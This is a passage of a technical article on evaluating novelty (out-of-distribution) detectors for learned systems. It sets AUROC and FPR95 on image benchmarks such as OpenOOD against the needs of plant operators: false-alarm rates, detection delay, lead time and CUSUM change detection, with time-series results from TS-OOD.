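# Benchmark scores and warning lead time in the evaluation of novelty detectors

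## How novelty detectors are scored, and what a stream adds

A novelty detector, or out-of-distribution (OOD) detector, gives each input to a learned system a score that is higher when the input looks less like the training data. Data from the training distribution is in-distribution (ID), or normal, and all other data is out-of-distribution, or novel. When the score passes a limit, the detector raises an alarm, and a person or a backup system can step in.

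Trained models need such a monitor because they often give no sign of trouble on unusual inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to recognize handwritten digits, and the network classified it with 91% confidence. A classifier's mistake is a wrong label, but a learned controller's mistake is a wrong action, such as opening a valve or swinging an arm. A learned controller is a control policy produced by training rather than designed by an engineer, for example through reinforcement learning, which reinforces actions that lead to reward. Such a policy has no guaranteed behavior outside its training distribution, as Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew point out in *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), so a failed sensor or a changed machine can degrade its control without anyone noticing.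 A timely alarm makes it possible to switch to a safer controller.

Researchers mostly rank detectors by AUROC, a single number computed from separate samples, usually images. The operator of a plant, a power grid or a robot wants alarms early enough to act on, and few false ones. Experiments are needed to show how well AUROC predicts this in practice, but simple arithmetic explains much of the gap between a detector's AUROC and its usefulness to an operator.

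### From a score to AUROC

To get an alarm out of a score $S$, somebody has to pick a threshold $\tau$ and flag every input with $S > \tau$. Two rates then describe the detector at that threshold:

$$TPR(\tau) = P(S > \tau \mid \text{novel}), \qquad FPR(\tau) = P(S > \tau \mid \text{normal}).$$

The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of novel samples above the threshold, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal samples above it. With the threshold higher than every score, both rates are zero. As it comes down both climb, until the detector flags everything and both equal one. Plotting TPR against FPR along the way gives the receiver operating characteristic, or ROC curve, and AUROC is the area under it:

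$$AUROC = \int_0^1 TPR \; d(FPR) = P(S^+ > S^-) + \tfrac{1}{2} P(S^+ = S^-).$$

Here $S^+$ is the score of a randomly chosen novel sample and $S^-$ that of a randomly chosen normal one. The right-hand side, which the survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) gives in this form, is easier to interpret. If we pair every novel sample with every normal one, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the novel sample has the higher score, with ties counted as half. A test set of 100 novel and 1,000 normal samples contains 100,000 such pairs. A detector that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

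Hendrycks and Gimpel adopted AUROC because it needs no threshold, which was sensible for comparing methods nobody had yet deployed. In a footnote, they added a rough scale (above 90% "excellent", 80% to 90% "good") that they called debatable. Other researchers followed them. In *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023) reviewed how researchers evaluate these detectors and found no work that omitted AUROC.

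### A strict threshold can reverse the ranking

AUROC averages a detector's performance over all thresholds, but a deployed detector runs at only one, which in a plant has to be strict. Two hypothetical detectors show how much this difference can matter.

Detector A's scores for normal samples follow a Gaussian distribution. Its scores for novel samples follow a second Gaussian of the same width, shifted upward by 2.33 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.95. If the operator can tolerate a false-positive rate of at most 0.1%, the threshold must be at least 3.09 standard deviations above the normal mean. At 3.09, the threshold is 0.76 standard deviations above the novel mean, so only about 22% of novel samples exceed it.

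Detector B scores half of the novel samples above every normal sample, and the other half get scores indistinguishable from normal ones. Its AUROC is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. At the same 0.1% false-positive rate, it catches about 50% of novel samples, because the half it can separate scores far above the threshold.

| False-positive rate | A catches (AUROC 0.95) | B catches (AUROC 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
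| 0.1% | 22% | 50% |
| 1% | 50% | 50.5% |
| 5% | 75% | 52.5% |
| 10% | 85% | 55% |

The ROC curves for detectors A and B cross just above a false-positive rate of 1%. A does better at all higher rates, which make up nearly the whole plot, so it has the larger area under the curve (AUROC). B is the better choice for an operator who can tolerate only rates below the crossing, at least if the kinds of novelty it misses are not the dangerous ones. AUROC doesn't show which detector is better at low false-positive rates or which kinds of novelty each one misses.

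Medical statisticians have long criticized this. *The clinical meaning of the area under a receiver operating characteristic curve* objects that the area averages over operating points of no clinical use. It describes a common fix, the partial area, which covers only false-positive rates from zero to the highest acceptable rate. However, comparisons using the partial area can lack statistical power, and the result can depend on the chosen cut-off.

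Real detectors show a milder version of the effect. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a detector that works from a classifier's output probabilities, using a classifier trained on small photographs of ten kinds of object. They set the threshold to flag 5% of normal images and kept it fixed. ODIN missed 4% of the novel images from one collection, 11% from a second, and 51% from a third, which consists of photographed house numbers. Its AUROC on the house numbers was 89.9%, just below "excellent" on the old scale, which gave no indication that it would miss so many at this threshold. AUROC did rank the detectors correctly here. On each of the three collections, whichever of ODIN and a second detector had the higher AUROC also missed fewer images at the 5% setting.

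The same authors object to how benchmarks choose thresholds. Novel test sets range from near-OOD sets, which closely resemble the training data, to far-OOD sets, which plainly differ from it, and evaluators often choose a new threshold for each set. A deployed detector has one threshold, and whoever sets it does not know what kind of novelty the detector will encounter.

Alongside AUROC, papers often report the false-positive rate at the threshold that catches 95% of novel samples, usually called FPR95. This metric suits an operator poorly because it fixes the detection rate and leaves the false-alarm rate uncontrolled. *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) also gives the formulation a plant would want, the highest true-positive rate at a false-positive rate chosen beforehand. The label "FPR95" is also used inconsistently. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs*, it means the share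 of novel samples missed when 5% of normal ones are flagged. AUROC avoids this ambiguity because it is the same whichever class is called positive.

### The order of the samples drops out

The pairwise formula ignores time, so shuffling the scored samples of a recording doesn't change its AUROC. This is harmless for a collection of photographs, but for a stream it leaves out what an operator most needs to know, which is how early the warning comes.

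Suppose a fault has its onset, the start of the abnormal condition, at step 0 and ends in a failure at step 100. The detector scores 30 of the steps from 1 to 100 higher than anything seen in normal operation. The other 70 get scores typical of normal operation, below the alarm threshold. AUROC is then 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, whatever order the scores come in. If the 30 high scores come first, the alarm sounds at step 1 and the operator has 99 steps to act. If they come last, the alarm sounds at step 71 and the operator has 29 steps.

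*Rethinking Metrics and Benchmarks of Video Anomaly Detection* (2025) makes the same complaint in video surveillance, criticising AUROC for treating each prediction as independent and for its insensitivity to latency. Work on time series has produced a number of substitutes, but some of them also ignore latency. Point adjustment, a popular one, counts every step of an abnormal stretch as detected once the detector has flagged any step in it, as *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) explains. Both orders in the example above would therefore earn credit for all 100 steps. A stricter variant in *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) gives credit only when the alarm falls within the first *k* steps. With *k* = 20, the early order passes and the late one counts as a complete miss. This variant takes some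 account of timing, but an alarm at any of the first 20 steps earns the same credit, and an alarm at step 21 earns none.

Time can also inflate AUROC. Mittag and colleagues tested eight detectors on a simulated lunar lander controlled by a trained policy. They also took runs without any fault and labelled everything after step 166 as abnormal. A sound detector should score 0.5 on that test because there is no fault to detect. One of the eight, which measures how fast neighbouring trajectories drift apart, reached 0.812 because its scores tend to rise late in a landing whether or not anything is wrong. On runs with real faults, it had averaged 0.901. When the researchers compared its scores after the fault only with fault-free scores from the same time steps, the figure fell to 0.539, close to guessing. An AUROC that compares earlier and later parts of a recording may therefore reflect elapsed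 time rather than the fault.

### Detection delay and lead time

Two quantities put time back. Detection delay is the time from onset to the first alarm after it. Lead time is the time from a valid alarm to the failure it warns of. For a single fault that ends in failure they are tied together:

$$\text{lead time} = (\text{time from onset to failure}) - (\text{detection delay}).$$

Delay is easier to measure than lead time in a simulator, because the experimenter injects the fault and knows exactly when it started. In records from a real plant, lead time is often easier to measure, because the time of a pump's failure is logged but nobody knows when the pump began to fail.

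Both quantities need a rule for faults that never trigger an alarm. Mittag and colleagues record such a run at the largest possible delay, which is 334 steps in their lander experiment. This prevents a detector from scoring well by never raising an alarm. However, an average delay of 250 steps can then mean that the detector catches every fault late, or that it catches some promptly and misses the rest, and these problems call for different remedies.

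A delay is also meaningful only with a limit on false alarms. A useless detector that flags half of all samples at random will raise a flag within two steps of any onset on average, which is faster than most serious methods. A fair comparison therefore starts with a false-alarm budget, the highest acceptable false-alarm rate, and sets every detector's threshold to meet it before comparing delays.

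Lead time depends on the equipment and its controller as well as the detector. A ten-minute detection delay leaves fifty minutes of warning on a furnace that takes an hour to overheat, but none on a compressor that fails in five minutes. If a tank leaks and its controller holds the level steady by opening the inlet valve, the tank takes longer to run dry, which lengthens the time from onset to failure. But the level signal also stays normal for longer, so a detector that monitors the level will alarm later. Whether the operator gets more or less warning depends on which effect is larger, and using a detector that also monitored the valve position would change the result again.

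With a learned controller this loop is harder to predict, since the policy's response to unfamiliar inputs may hasten the failure. Mittag and colleagues stress that every action alters the states that follow, so the policy helps to produce the detector's future inputs. They inject faults such as a stuck actuator into a live simulation, because a recording edited afterwards would not contain the controller's reaction. Lead times can therefore be used to compare detectors only if they come from the same runs, since they also depend on the plant and the controller.

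If an operator acts on the alarm and prevents the failure, the lead time has no end point. Evaluators can therefore measure lead time only in runs where nobody intervened, which means simulations, old logs and destructive tests.

### From a false-positive rate to alarms a day

The number of false flags a detector raises each day depends on its false-positive rate and how often it makes a decision. A detector that decides once a minute makes 1,440 decisions a day, so a false-positive rate of 1% produces about 14 false flags daily, and a rate of 0.1% produces one or two. A robot that checks its inputs ten times a second makes 864,000 decisions a day, so a rate of 0.1% produces 864 false flags. AUROC does not account for the decision rate, so a detector with the same ROC curve on two machines can be tolerable on one and intolerable on the other.

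When faults are rare, a detector with a high AUROC can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a plant has one thirty-minute fault in a month, and its detector catches 90% of abnormal minutes at a 1% false-positive rate. The month yields 27 correct flags and about 432 false ones. AUROC does not reflect this imbalance because it combines two rates, one calculated only over abnormal minutes and the other only over normal minutes. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026), a paper on time-series anomalies, therefore warns that AUROC can look optimistic when anomalies are rare. *CAGI, the Critical Assessment of Genome Interpretation, establishes progress and prospects*, a report on a series of genetics prediction contests, instead lists insensitivity to class imbalance among AUROC's useful features. This insensitivity helps when comparing scores across test sets with different proportions of faults, but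 it also means that AUROC does not give the share of alarms at a particular site that will be real.

Fourteen false flags a day can amount to fewer than fourteen alarms, because successive samples from a physical process resemble each other. A boiler that runs a little hot at 3:00 is still a little hot at 3:01, so if a normal sample exceeds the threshold, the next one probably will too. An operator experiences such a run of flags as one event. An alarm episode is therefore a continuous run of samples above the threshold, counted once. If false flags come in runs that average seven minutes, the 14 a day form about two episodes. If successive samples were independent, there would be close to fourteen. The false-positive rate is 1% in both cases, so it doesn't show how many alarms an operator would get. Guidelines for control rooms use the number of alarms, not the number of flagged samples.

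Counting episodes is established practice in parts of the literature. Mittag and colleagues merge each run of flagged steps into one detection, and *DQE* (2026) describes segment-wise measures that treat each segment as a single unit. But a score that hovers around the threshold can break one disturbance into a dozen short episodes, so a study that reports alarm counts should also give its rule for joining episodes.

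### CUSUM, and the price of patience

So far each alarm has depended on a single sample. Change detection, a statistical field much older than novelty detection, starts from the observation that a weak sign repeated many times is strong evidence. Its standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), which E. S. Page proposed in 1954, adds up small deviations and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold.

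In the textbook version one knows the density of the data before the change, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$. Each observation $X_n$ contributes its log-likelihood ratio $\ell(X_n) = \log\,[f_1(X_n)/f_0(X_n)]$, which is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. The running total is

$$W_n = \max\bigl(0,\; W_{n-1} + \ell(X_n)\bigr), \qquad W_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm as soon as $W_n \geq b$. The zero in the formula does a lot of work. Without it, a long healthy period would drive the sum far below zero, and a later fault would have to climb out of that hole before anyone heard of it. The textbook chapter *Change Detection Algorithms* describes Page's idea as restarting a statistical test each time it comes out in favour of "no change".

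A novelty detector outputs a score but no densities, so practitioners use a simpler form. Mittag and colleagues replace $\ell(X_n)$ with $e_t - v - k$, where $e_t$ is the monitored quantity, $v$ its mean in normal operation, and $k$ a slack term. The slack provides the downward drift that the log-likelihood ratio already has; with $k = 0$ the sum would wander upward on noise alone. If $v = 0$, $k = 0.5$, and the alarm threshold is 4, readings of 0.2, −0.4, 1.5, 1.2, 1.8 and 1.6 give totals of 0, 0, 1.0, 1.7, 3.0 and 4.1. The last total raises the alarm, although no single reading reached 2.

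Lowering the threshold $b$ makes the alarm sound earlier but also causes more false alarms. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with noise whose mean rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at sample 500, a shift too small to see by eye. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM alarms 60 samples after the change. With a threshold of 1, it would have raised a false alarm at sample 112. These results come from a single run, so the 60-sample delay is not an average.

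The usual measure of false alarms in this field is the mean time to a false alarm, also called the average run length, which is the average time the procedure runs on normal data before it raises an alarm. Its reciprocal is the false-alarm rate. If a detector applies a simple threshold to independent samples and makes one decision a minute, a 1% false-positive rate gives a mean time of 100 minutes.

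Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, turned the trade-off into a problem with a solution. As the review *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts, he required the mean time to a false alarm to be at least some chosen value and asked which procedure then has the smallest worst-case expected delay. He proved that CUSUM attains the optimum in the limit as false alarms become very rare. Later work, which Xie and colleagues summarise, showed that a slightly modified CUSUM is exactly optimal at every false-alarm rate. In the limit the delay follows a short formula,

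$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\log(\text{mean time to false alarm})}{D(f_1 \| f_0)},$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how distinguishable the two distributions are and equals the average of $\ell$ after the change.

Delay grows only logarithmically as false alarms become rarer. For a shift of one standard deviation in Gaussian noise, $D$ is 0.5, and making false alarms ten times rarer adds fewer than five samples of delay. Small faults take much longer to detect because $D$, which is in the denominator, falls with the square of the shift. A fault one tenth as large has one hundredth of the divergence and, in the limit of rare false alarms, a hundred times the delay.

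AUROC also leaves out the rule that turns scores into alarms, which affects how long detection takes. For the shift of one standard deviation, a single sample separates normal from novel with an AUROC of only 0.76. If one false alarm a day is allowed at one sample a minute, a threshold on single samples must be set so high that it takes about 71 minutes, on average, to catch the change. CUSUM takes about 15 minutes on the same samples, by the formula above. A mediocre score with a rule that accumulates evidence over several samples can therefore detect a change sooner than a better score with a rule that judges each sample alone.

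The classical proofs assume that samples are independent and that the distributions before and after the change are known, but control data often violates these assumptions. *State-of-the-Art in Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2011) calls the mean time to a false alarm an acceptable measure for independent samples, which a plant's signals are not. CUSUM adds up a run of slightly high normal readings just as it adds up a fault, so on correlated data it will alarm more often than the formulas predict. An engineer who wants one false alarm a day has to find the threshold on long recordings of normal operation.

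## Image benchmarks, and the same detectors on time series

Most published AUROC figures for novelty detectors come from tests on photographs, and for years each research group chose its own tests. In *OpenOOD*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) complained that some groups reported results only on datasets that suited their method. Scores on some tests had also saturated above 99%, where a further gain of 0.2 points means little. *OpenOOD* provided a shared codebase with 35 methods and nine benchmarks. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tightened the protocol and ran a wider range of methods on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs.

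OpenOOD ranks detectors by AUROC and does so carefully, so if its rankings do not carry over to an industrial plant or a robot, sloppy experiments are probably not the reason.

### What the suites contain

In each OOD benchmark, a network first learns to sort one collection of images into categories. The detector then has to tell new images of those categories from images of categories the network never learned. Version 1.5 has four such benchmarks:

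| Training images | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small photographs of ten and a hundred kinds of object. Their near-OOD sets show other objects, while the far-OOD sets show handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery. ImageNet-1K has a thousand categories, and ImageNet-200 is a subset of it. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 other categories in ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-picked images.

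ImageNet has a thousand training categories, so it is hard to say which other categories are "near". Zhang and colleagues therefore sorted the ImageNet test sets by how well existing detectors did on them, and called the difficult ones near. This sorting produces part of the gap between near and far scores on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, where they sorted by content, the gap sometimes reverses. For example, MSP (maximum softmax probability), the simplest detector in the suite, scores 0.803 on the near sets and 0.778 on the far ones. MSP is the Hendrycks and Gimpel baseline, which treats an input as novel when the classifier's highest class probability is low.

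The same paper formally defines "out-of-distribution", which it says earlier work had not done. Under its definition, for any share δ below 1, there must be a region that holds more than δ of the novel distribution's probability and practically none of the training distribution's. Pictures of cars meet this definition for a classifier of animals, but many faults in an industrial plant don't. If a sensor has Gaussian noise and a fault raises its mean reading by one standard deviation, the healthy sensor still occasionally produces readings in every range that the faulty one does, so no such region exists. CUSUM can detect that shift in about 15 samples, even though the shift isn't out-of-distribution under this definition.

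The two ImageNet benchmarks also have a full-spectrum variant. The novel images stay the same, but the normal set also includes three more collections: ImageNet-C, with 15 kinds of image corruption at five severities; ImageNet-R, with changes of style; and ImageNet-V2, a resampled version of the original test set. A detector loses points for flagging a blurred dog as novel, because the image still shows a known class.

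Whether a detector should lose points for flagging such altered images depends on the task. Another software library, PyTorch-OOD, favours detectors that flag them, which Zhang and colleagues criticise as inconsistent with human perception. Their argument is good for a system that recognises objects. For a learned controller, though, a blurred camera or a noisy sensor may be the fault the operator most wants to know about, and full-spectrum scoring would penalise the detector that reports it.

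### No detector leads everywhere

Five detectors illustrate how much the ranking changes from one training dataset to another. KNN measures how far an input is from its nearest training examples in the network's internal features. MDS measures the distance from the input's features to the average for each class, scaled by how much the features normally vary. ReAct caps unusually large activations before computing a score, and ASH deletes most of the activations in a late layer and simplifies the rest.

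| Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.880 | 0.907 | 0.760 | 0.852 |
| KNN | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.711 | 0.902 |
| MDS | 0.842 | 0.897 | 0.554 | 0.743 |
| ReAct | 0.871 | 0.904 | 0.774 | 0.937 |
| ASH | 0.753 | 0.785 | 0.782 | 0.957 |

ASH has the best ImageNet scores in the table and the worst CIFAR-10 scores. KNN beats MSP on three of the four groups and loses by five points on the fourth. Scores also depend on the network. ASH and ReAct lead on ImageNet when the classifier is a ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, but do significantly worse on transformers. Someone choosing a detector for a new kind of data would choose differently depending on which column they used.

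Training on deliberately altered images helps detection. The highest near-OOD score Zhang and colleagues recorded on ImageNet-1K was 0.822, which ASH reached with a network trained using AugMix, a method that blends clean images with distorted copies. These figures predate 2025, so newer methods may well score higher.

Nearly all scores are lower on the full-spectrum variant. MSP falls from 0.760 to 0.608 on the near sets and from 0.852 to 0.723 on the far ones. A score of 0.608 means that in about four of every ten pairs of one normal and one novel image, the detector rates the normal image as more novel. MOS, which groups categories into a two-level hierarchy, falls the least, from 0.729 to 0.662.

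Large pretrained models offer one way to recover some of this. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) adapted CLIP, a model trained on a very large set of captioned images, and reported near-OOD margins of 15.26% and 18.88% over existing methods on the two full-spectrum benchmarks. CLIP may have already seen many of the "novel" categories during its own training, so these results are hard to compare with those of a network trained only on the benchmark's training set. It is also unclear what the equivalent of CLIP would be for the sensors of one particular plant.

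### Two metrics called FPR@95

Both versions of OpenOOD report AUROC, AUPR and FPR@95 (the FPR95 of the previous section). AUPR is the area under the curve of precision (the share of flags that are correct) against recall (also called the true-positive rate). The meaning of FPR@95 depends on which class counts as positive, and the two versions differ in which one they use.

Yang and colleagues treat normal images as positive, so they set the detector to flag 5% of normal images and report the share of novel images it misses. At one decision a minute, this setting produces 72 false flags a day for every detector. Zhang and colleagues treat novel images as positive and report the share of normal images the detector flags when it catches 95% of novel ones.

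The choice of convention changes FPR@95 greatly for some detectors and not at all for others. Detector A from the previous section has an FPR@95 of about 25% under either convention because its two score distributions have the same shape. Detector B, which can recognise only half of the novel samples, has an FPR@95 of 47.5% under the 2022 convention because it misses that share of novel samples. The 2023 convention requires it to catch 95% of novel samples, including nine-tenths of those it can't recognise. To do that, it has to flag nine-tenths of normal samples too, so its FPR@95 rises to 90%. In a plant, that rate would mean 1,296 false flags a day.

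Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite the 2022 suite as one example of this mismatch, which also appears elsewhere in the literature. Readers need to check how each paper defines FPR@95 before comparing scores. The 2022 convention at least sets a fixed false-alarm rate, but 72 false flags a day is far too many for most plants.

### Why a fixed suite is worth having

Without such a suite, researchers did not choose datasets consistently, as Zhang and colleagues found when they charted those used in more than 100 papers from leading conferences. Some researchers had even tuned their detectors on the novel images they later used for testing, which inflates the score and doesn't show how well a detector handles novel images it hasn't seen.

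OpenOOD v1.5 reserves separate validation images for tuning, with categories that don't appear in the test. It also removes test images that actually belong to a training category, including 1,203 from Tiny ImageNet that overlap with CIFAR. It trains each method three times, except on ImageNet-1K. A public protocol makes errors much easier to find and fix. OpenOOD v1.5 reports one from the first version, where some novel categories available for training also appeared in the test, which turned novelty detection into ordinary classification.

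Benchmarks also have a decent reason to leave the threshold out. A hospital, a warehouse and a refinery tolerate very different numbers of false alarms, so any threshold the organisers chose would suit few users. With AUROC, whoever deploys the detector can choose the threshold. AUROC can also expose weak methods without one. RankFeat, a 2022 method, scored 0.382 on the far sets of ImageNet-200, well below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and no threshold would make it perform well there.

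A suite like this works well for ruling out detectors that don't work on images. Three lines of criticism apply to using it for the harder task of choosing a detector for control data.

### Separation between scores

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Two detectors can both reach a perfect 1.0 although one leaves a wide gap between normal and novel scores and the other a hairline. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues argue that the wide gap is safer, because a slightly misplaced threshold does less harm. They propose the area under the threshold curve, AUTC, for scores that run from 0 to 1:

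$$AUTC = \frac{1}{2}\left(\int_0^1 FPR(\tau)\,d\tau + \int_0^1 FNR(\tau)\,d\tau\right),$$

where FNR, the false-negative rate, is the share of novel samples missed. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that guesses.

The formula is simpler than it looks. For a score between 0 and 1, the first integral equals the average score of normal samples, and the second equals one minus the average score of novel samples. Hence

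$$AUTC = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + \text{mean normal score} - \text{mean novel score}\right).$$

AUTC therefore measures only the distance between two averages. The tails of the distributions determine how many alarms a strict threshold produces, but they affect AUTC only through those averages.

The paper's own experiment compares ODIN with SNGP, a network whose output layer estimates how far an input lies from the training data. On Tiny ImageNet, ODIN has the better AUROC (0.991 against 0.974), but SNGP has the better AUTC (0.264 against 0.336; lower is better). At the 5% setting from the previous section, ODIN misses 4.3% of the novel images and SNGP misses 14.1%, so AUTC ranks the worse detector higher. The metrics agreed on the other two test collections.

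Rescaling the scores also changes AUTC. For example, squaring every score and the threshold leaves every alarm unchanged but changes AUTC. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge this sensitivity and recommend also reporting a result at a fixed threshold.

Their advice to set that threshold on normal data or a separate validation set is more useful than the metric. When they set it where the false positive and miss rates were equal on CIFAR-100, ODIN flagged 19.6% of normal images and SNGP 16.2%. At one decision a minute, those rates would produce about 280 and 230 false flags a day, too many for any control room to use.

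### Failures as the thing to detect

A more basic objection is that novelty is the wrong target. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, observe that many researchers propose detectors to catch a classifier's mistakes, then test whether the detectors can tell one dataset from another. A classifier can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one. The usual test counts accepting a familiar image as correct even when the classifier mislabels it.

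They score detectors by the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), which is the share of errors among the most confident predictions, averaged over all possible cut-offs. Suppose a classifier makes four predictions which, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong and right. The error shares among the top one, two, three and four predictions are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, for an average of 0.146. If the wrong prediction had come last, the average would have been 0.063. AURC also falls when the classifier is more accurate, so adding easily detected mistakes to the test doesn't improve a detector's score.

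The resulting benchmark, FD-Shifts, covers six image collections and several kinds of change: corrupted images, unseen varieties of known categories (such as a new breed of ape), and entirely new categories. Jaeger and colleagues found that no published method beat the plain softmax baseline across that range. OOD methods did best mainly when the novel images were far from the training data.

On iWildCam, a set of wildlife-camera photographs, a Mahalanobis-distance detector that had recently set the standard for novelty detection got an AURC of 0.188 on ordinary test images. The softmax baseline on the same type of network got 0.086, meaning it accepted fewer than half as many errors on average. When a network trained on house numbers was shown CIFAR-10 objects, the Mahalanobis detector did slightly better, with 0.049 against the baseline's 0.053.

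The team also found that many comparisons had accidentally understated the performance of the MSP baseline. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, softmax rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. For a transformer trained on CIFAR-10, switching to 64 bits raised the baseline's AUROC for detecting wrong predictions from 0.859 to 0.949. Rounding may explain a good deal of the advantage that some published methods showed over MSP on such networks.

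For a controller, the counterpart of a wrong label is a run that ends in failure. Many unfamiliar inputs never lead to failure, so the objection applies to controllers too, but only partly, because AURC is based on whether the present output is wrong. In the earlier example of the leaking tank, every action may be correct for an hour before the inlet valve reaches its limit. An alarm during that hour would be the most useful one for the operator, but a test that credited only the detection of bad actions would count it as a false alarm.

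### How certain the false-positive rate is

The third criticism is that evaluators estimate the false-positive rate from a limited set of normal samples, so the true rate may be higher. Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) correct for this in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)* by using conformal prediction, a family of methods that turn scores into statements with a guaranteed error rate.

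If one sets a threshold from $n$ independent normal samples and aims for a false-positive rate $\alpha$, the true rate is itself random and follows a known distribution:

$$FPR \sim \text{Beta}(\ell,\; n+1-\ell), \qquad \ell = \lfloor (n+1)\alpha \rfloor.$$

Novello and colleagues checked the formula on 530,000 spare photographs of house numbers. They split the photographs into 53 sets of 10,000, calculated a threshold from each, and measured the true rate on the remaining photographs. The spread of the measured rates closely matched the prediction.

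They then replaced the measured false-positive rate with an upper bound that holds at every threshold at once with 99% confidence, and recomputed AUROC. On CIFAR-10's near sets, KNN went from 0.907 to 0.897 and MSP from 0.877 to 0.866. Most detectors lost one or two points, and the same detector stayed on top in each of the six groups of test sets, so the correction does little to the ranking. It does suggest caution about claimed gains of a fraction of a point, although detectors tested on the same images share some of their sampling error, so a small gap between them isn't necessarily noise. The bound covers only errors on normal images and doesn't show how a detector will do on a kind of novelty missing from the test.

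The uncertainty is much larger at the strict thresholds that plants need. Suppose an engineer has 1,000 normal samples and wants a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The engineer then sets the threshold at the highest normal score, and the formula gives a 13.5% chance that the true rate is more than double the target. The formula assumes independent samples, but consecutive readings from one boiler are correlated, so the real risk is higher.

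### From class labels to continuous outputs

All of these benchmarks score a classifier, while many controllers output continuous quantities such as a torque or a valve position. Zhang and colleagues include a small experiment closer to that case, using a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of the face. They showed it surface patterns and scenery, which are very different from faces. Guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5. MLS, a detector that uses the network's largest raw output, had an AUROC of 0.596 on the patterns and 0.415 on the scenery. EBO, which combines all the raw outputs into a single "energy", had 0.453 on the patterns and 0.637 on the scenery, so each detector did worse than guessing on one of the two sets.

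As Zhang and colleagues say, these results are evidence that their software works on other tasks. But the scores are poor, whereas EBO had reached 0.912 on the far sets of CIFAR-10. One network and three simple detectors are limited evidence, but they give little reason to expect that a detector that scores well on a classifier will also score well on a different task.

### TS-OOD: the same detectors on sensor recordings

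*TS-OOD* (Gungor, Rios and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether detectors developed for images also work on time series. It uses 13 public collections of multichannel recordings, including hand movements, handwriting and racket sports. The recordings have 8 to 1,751 time steps and 2 to 963 channels.

Earlier work often took its novel samples from a different dataset, which makes the task too easy because brain recordings look very different from heart recordings, regardless of what either contains. Gungor and colleagues instead split each dataset by class, training the network on the first half of the classes and using the second half as novel samples. Normal and novel samples therefore come from the same sensors and have the same number of channels. Each makes up half of the test data. This setup resembles near-OOD evaluation.

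They trained a ResNet adapted to one-dimensional signals, a transformer, and an LSTM, which carries a memory from one time step to the next. They ran eight detectors on each network, all of which work with an already trained classifier. Seven of them also appear in OpenOOD: MSP, ODIN, EBO, GradNorm, ReAct, DICE and MDS. The eighth was deep feature modelling (DFM), and they added two variants of it.

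The LSTM was clearly the worst at detection, although it is designed specifically for sequences. The ResNet did best on average, slightly ahead of the transformer. Most of the detectors performed poorly on all three, and the paper singles out ReAct and DICE as unreliable. ReAct had been one of the two strongest detectors on ImageNet with a ResNet.

In one experiment, the networks learned with a contrastive loss, which teaches a network to place altered copies of the same recording close together. Of several ways of altering the recordings, tested on selected collections, stretching and shrinking the signal's magnitude with a smooth curve worked best, with an AUROC of 0.634 averaged over detectors. The seven detectors shared with OpenOOD average 0.804 on the near sets of CIFAR-10 and 0.722 on those of ImageNet-1K. Both averages are well above 0.634, although the collections differ in too many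 ways for an exact comparison, and some of the time-series sets are tiny, with as few as 120 training recordings before the split.

The choice of alteration was among the largest influences on the scores. On the Libras dataset, the average was 0.76 with magnitude warping and 0.61 with added random noise. The ranking of the methods also varied between datasets. Contrastive training raised AUROC by an average of 4.3% over ordinary training, mostly because of gains for ReAct and DICE.

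### Why deep feature modelling did better

DFM ignores the classifier's final probabilities and looks at the features the network computes just before them. For each known class $c$, it finds the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ and the few directions $W_c$ along which that class varies most (its principal components). It then projects a new input's features $z$ onto those directions and measures what the projection leaves out:

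$$e_c(z) = \left\lVert (z-\mu_c) - W_c W_c^{\top}(z-\mu_c) \right\rVert.$$

For example, suppose two features always rise and fall together in normal data, so the points lie on the line through (−1, −1) and (1, 1). A new input at (1, −1) is as far from the centre as (1, 1), and each of its values is normal on its own. But its projection onto the line is (0, 0), which leaves an error of 1.41, while (1, 1) has an error of zero. Many machine faults look like this, such as when flow and motor power are each within their usual range but no longer rise and fall together.

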